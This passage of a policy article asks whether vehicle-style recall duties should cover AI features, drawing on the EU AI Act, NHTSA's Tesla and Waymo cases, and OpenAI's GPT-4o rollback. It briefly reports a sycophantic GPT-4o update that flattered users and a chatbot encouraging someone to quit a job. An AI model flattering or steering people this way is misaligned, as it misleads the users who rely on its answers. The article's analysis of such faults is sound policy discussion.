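| December 2, 2026 | New bans, including the one on tools for non-consensual sexual images |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives both of the later dates, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists the bans. AKOS says that since December 2, makers of older tools that generate images, audio, video or text have also had to follow the Act's transparency rules for such content. Those rules help people recognize AI output but don't require anyone to correct it.

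### AI features that fall outside

Most of the features in the earlier sections are probably not high-risk under the Act. Its list does not include email summaries, news alerts, suggested tab groups, screen snapshots or a general chatbot, unless someone uses them for a listed purpose. The Act classifies systems mainly by what they are for, not by how much damage they have done, so an email summary tool would probably not become high-risk even if an error caused someone serious harm, such as missing a court date.

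Education is less clear. The list includes AI that evaluates what students have learned and AI that detects forbidden behavior during tests. A tool that makes flashcards is probably outside, but a tutor that assesses students and decides what they study next could be inside. Turnitin's detector looks for forbidden behavior, but mostly in coursework, and it is debatable whether an essay written at home counts as a test. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the European Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The final version may settle some of these cases.

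Cars are mostly outside the scope too, because they have their own EU safety rules. An Autopilot recall in Europe would therefore not depend on Article 20.

Privacy, consumer protection and online safety laws can still apply to ordinary features, as Ofcom's investigation of X illustrates. But these laws are generally used to decide whether a company broke a rule, and they don't set out a routine for reporting a fault, correcting it and checking the correction.

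### How far the comparison holds

Software has a clear advantage in reach, but the rest of the recall process has no real counterpart for most AI features.

| | US vehicle recall | High-risk AI in the EU, from December 2027 | Ordinary AI feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unreasonable safety risk or a broken standard | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | No agreed threshold |
| Who must hear of it | NHTSA and owners | Distributors, deployers and, if there is a risk, authorities | Usually nobody |
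| What the company owes | Free repair, replacement or refund | Correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall | Whatever its terms promise |
| Who checks the remedy | NHTSA | National authorities | Journalists, researchers or customers, if they choose to |

AI features lack a threshold for recall, and this is the hardest part of the recall system to copy. People expect a language model to make some mistakes, and a provider can't remove them all. A summary tool that gets one message in 10,000 wrong might be more accurate than a tired person skimming the same mail. One possible standard is human performance, which Waymo uses when it compares its cars with human drivers, but this works only where people do the same task and someone has measured how well they do it. There is no human baseline for a tool that takes a screenshot every few seconds.

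Setting a threshold also requires weighing frequency against severity. NHTSA does this case by case. In April 2026 it closed an investigation of a Tesla feature that moves a parked car by remote control, because the incidents were rare and minor. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that none involved a major crash or an air bag going off, and that Tesla had dealt with the problems through ordinary updates. Car regulators have decades of crash data and rough agreement on how bad a broken leg is, but there is no such agreement about a false headline or a chatbot that encourages someone to quit a job.

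A recall law that only required notice to owners would require almost no notices for most AI features. Waymo didn't have to notify any owners, since it owned every car, and the rules on owner notices don't cover the families at the bus stops, who were the ones in danger. Most AI providers are in the same position as Waymo, because the model runs on their computers and users only send it requests. The law would have to require notice to the people the fault might have harmed, such as everyone who received a wrong summary or whose photo an image tool altered.

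### Arguments for a recall duty

A recall duty would give the public a record of what went wrong. Waymo's four-page report lists the cause of the fault, the date of the first incident, the number of citations and the dates of the fix. Outsiders could compare the company's account with footage from the school buses' cameras. Few AI companies publish anything comparable about their faults, although OpenAI did so voluntarily after the GPT-4o rollback.

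A recall process would also let someone other than the company decide whether the correction worked. Tesla reported almost all of its cars as remedied, but NHTSA had to run its own tests to find that the warnings started no sooner than before when something covered the camera. When Apple or X announced a restriction, reporters and researchers had to do that checking, and they could test only what an ordinary user can see. A regulator can demand internal data, such as the number of people who have turned an option on.

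Notifying users could reduce harm that a software fix can't. Suppose a faulty tool has given 1,000 people wrong medication advice. Correcting the tool protects future users, but those 1,000 people need a message saying which answers were wrong. If 30% of them read it in time to act, 300 people benefit. A provider that keeps users' conversations could often work out whom to contact, although searching them raises a privacy problem.

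The duty might not make withdrawals much faster. Waymo's fix began to reach cars 44 days after the first known incident, and Waymo decided on a recall only after the fix was finished. NHTSA's investigation and the schools' complaints may have put more pressure on the company than any deadline did. In a case like Apple's news summaries, a regulator that could open an investigation would probably help more than a five-day reporting rule.

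### Arguments against it

AI products change all the time, and most corrections are small. If a provider fixed 20 faults a month and each fix required a notice, users would get 240 notices a year and soon stop reading them. They would then miss the notices about dangerous faults among those about awkward phrasing.

A badly designed duty could also discourage companies from looking for faults or correcting them. Unlike an ordinary update, which attracts little attention, a recall brings headlines, paperwork and perhaps lawsuits. Elon Musk has objected to calling remote updates "recalls". If an engineer's bug report can start a legal process, some companies will write fewer bug reports. Voluntary correction works reasonably well in many cases, and NHTSA accepted it for Tesla's remote parking feature.

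Another objection is that regulators are slow. NHTSA has had its Autopilot query open since April 2024, and it opened its Waymo query almost a year after the company finished installing its fix. By then both companies had changed their software repeatedly. An AI regulator that took two years to assess a remedy would often be judging a model that no longer existed. It would also have to compete with the companies it regulated to hire people who understand these systems.

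These strong objections to a general duty are weaker against a narrow one. A law could let companies fix wrong tab names and clumsy summaries through ordinary updates, and require a report only for faults that have caused, or could easily cause, serious and lasting harm to many people. The report could be as short as Waymo's and would state what went wrong, who was exposed, what the company changed and how it knows that the change worked. A regulator could test the few cases that looked doubtful.

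Even a narrow duty would need a numerical threshold or a definition that companies could apply on the day a fault appears. Sexualized images of children would clearly qualify, and a misfiled email would not. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would be much harder to classify, because each flattering answer was mild and nobody knows how many people acted on one. OpenAI removed the update within four days, and a regulator would probably have needed longer than that to decide whether it was a defect.
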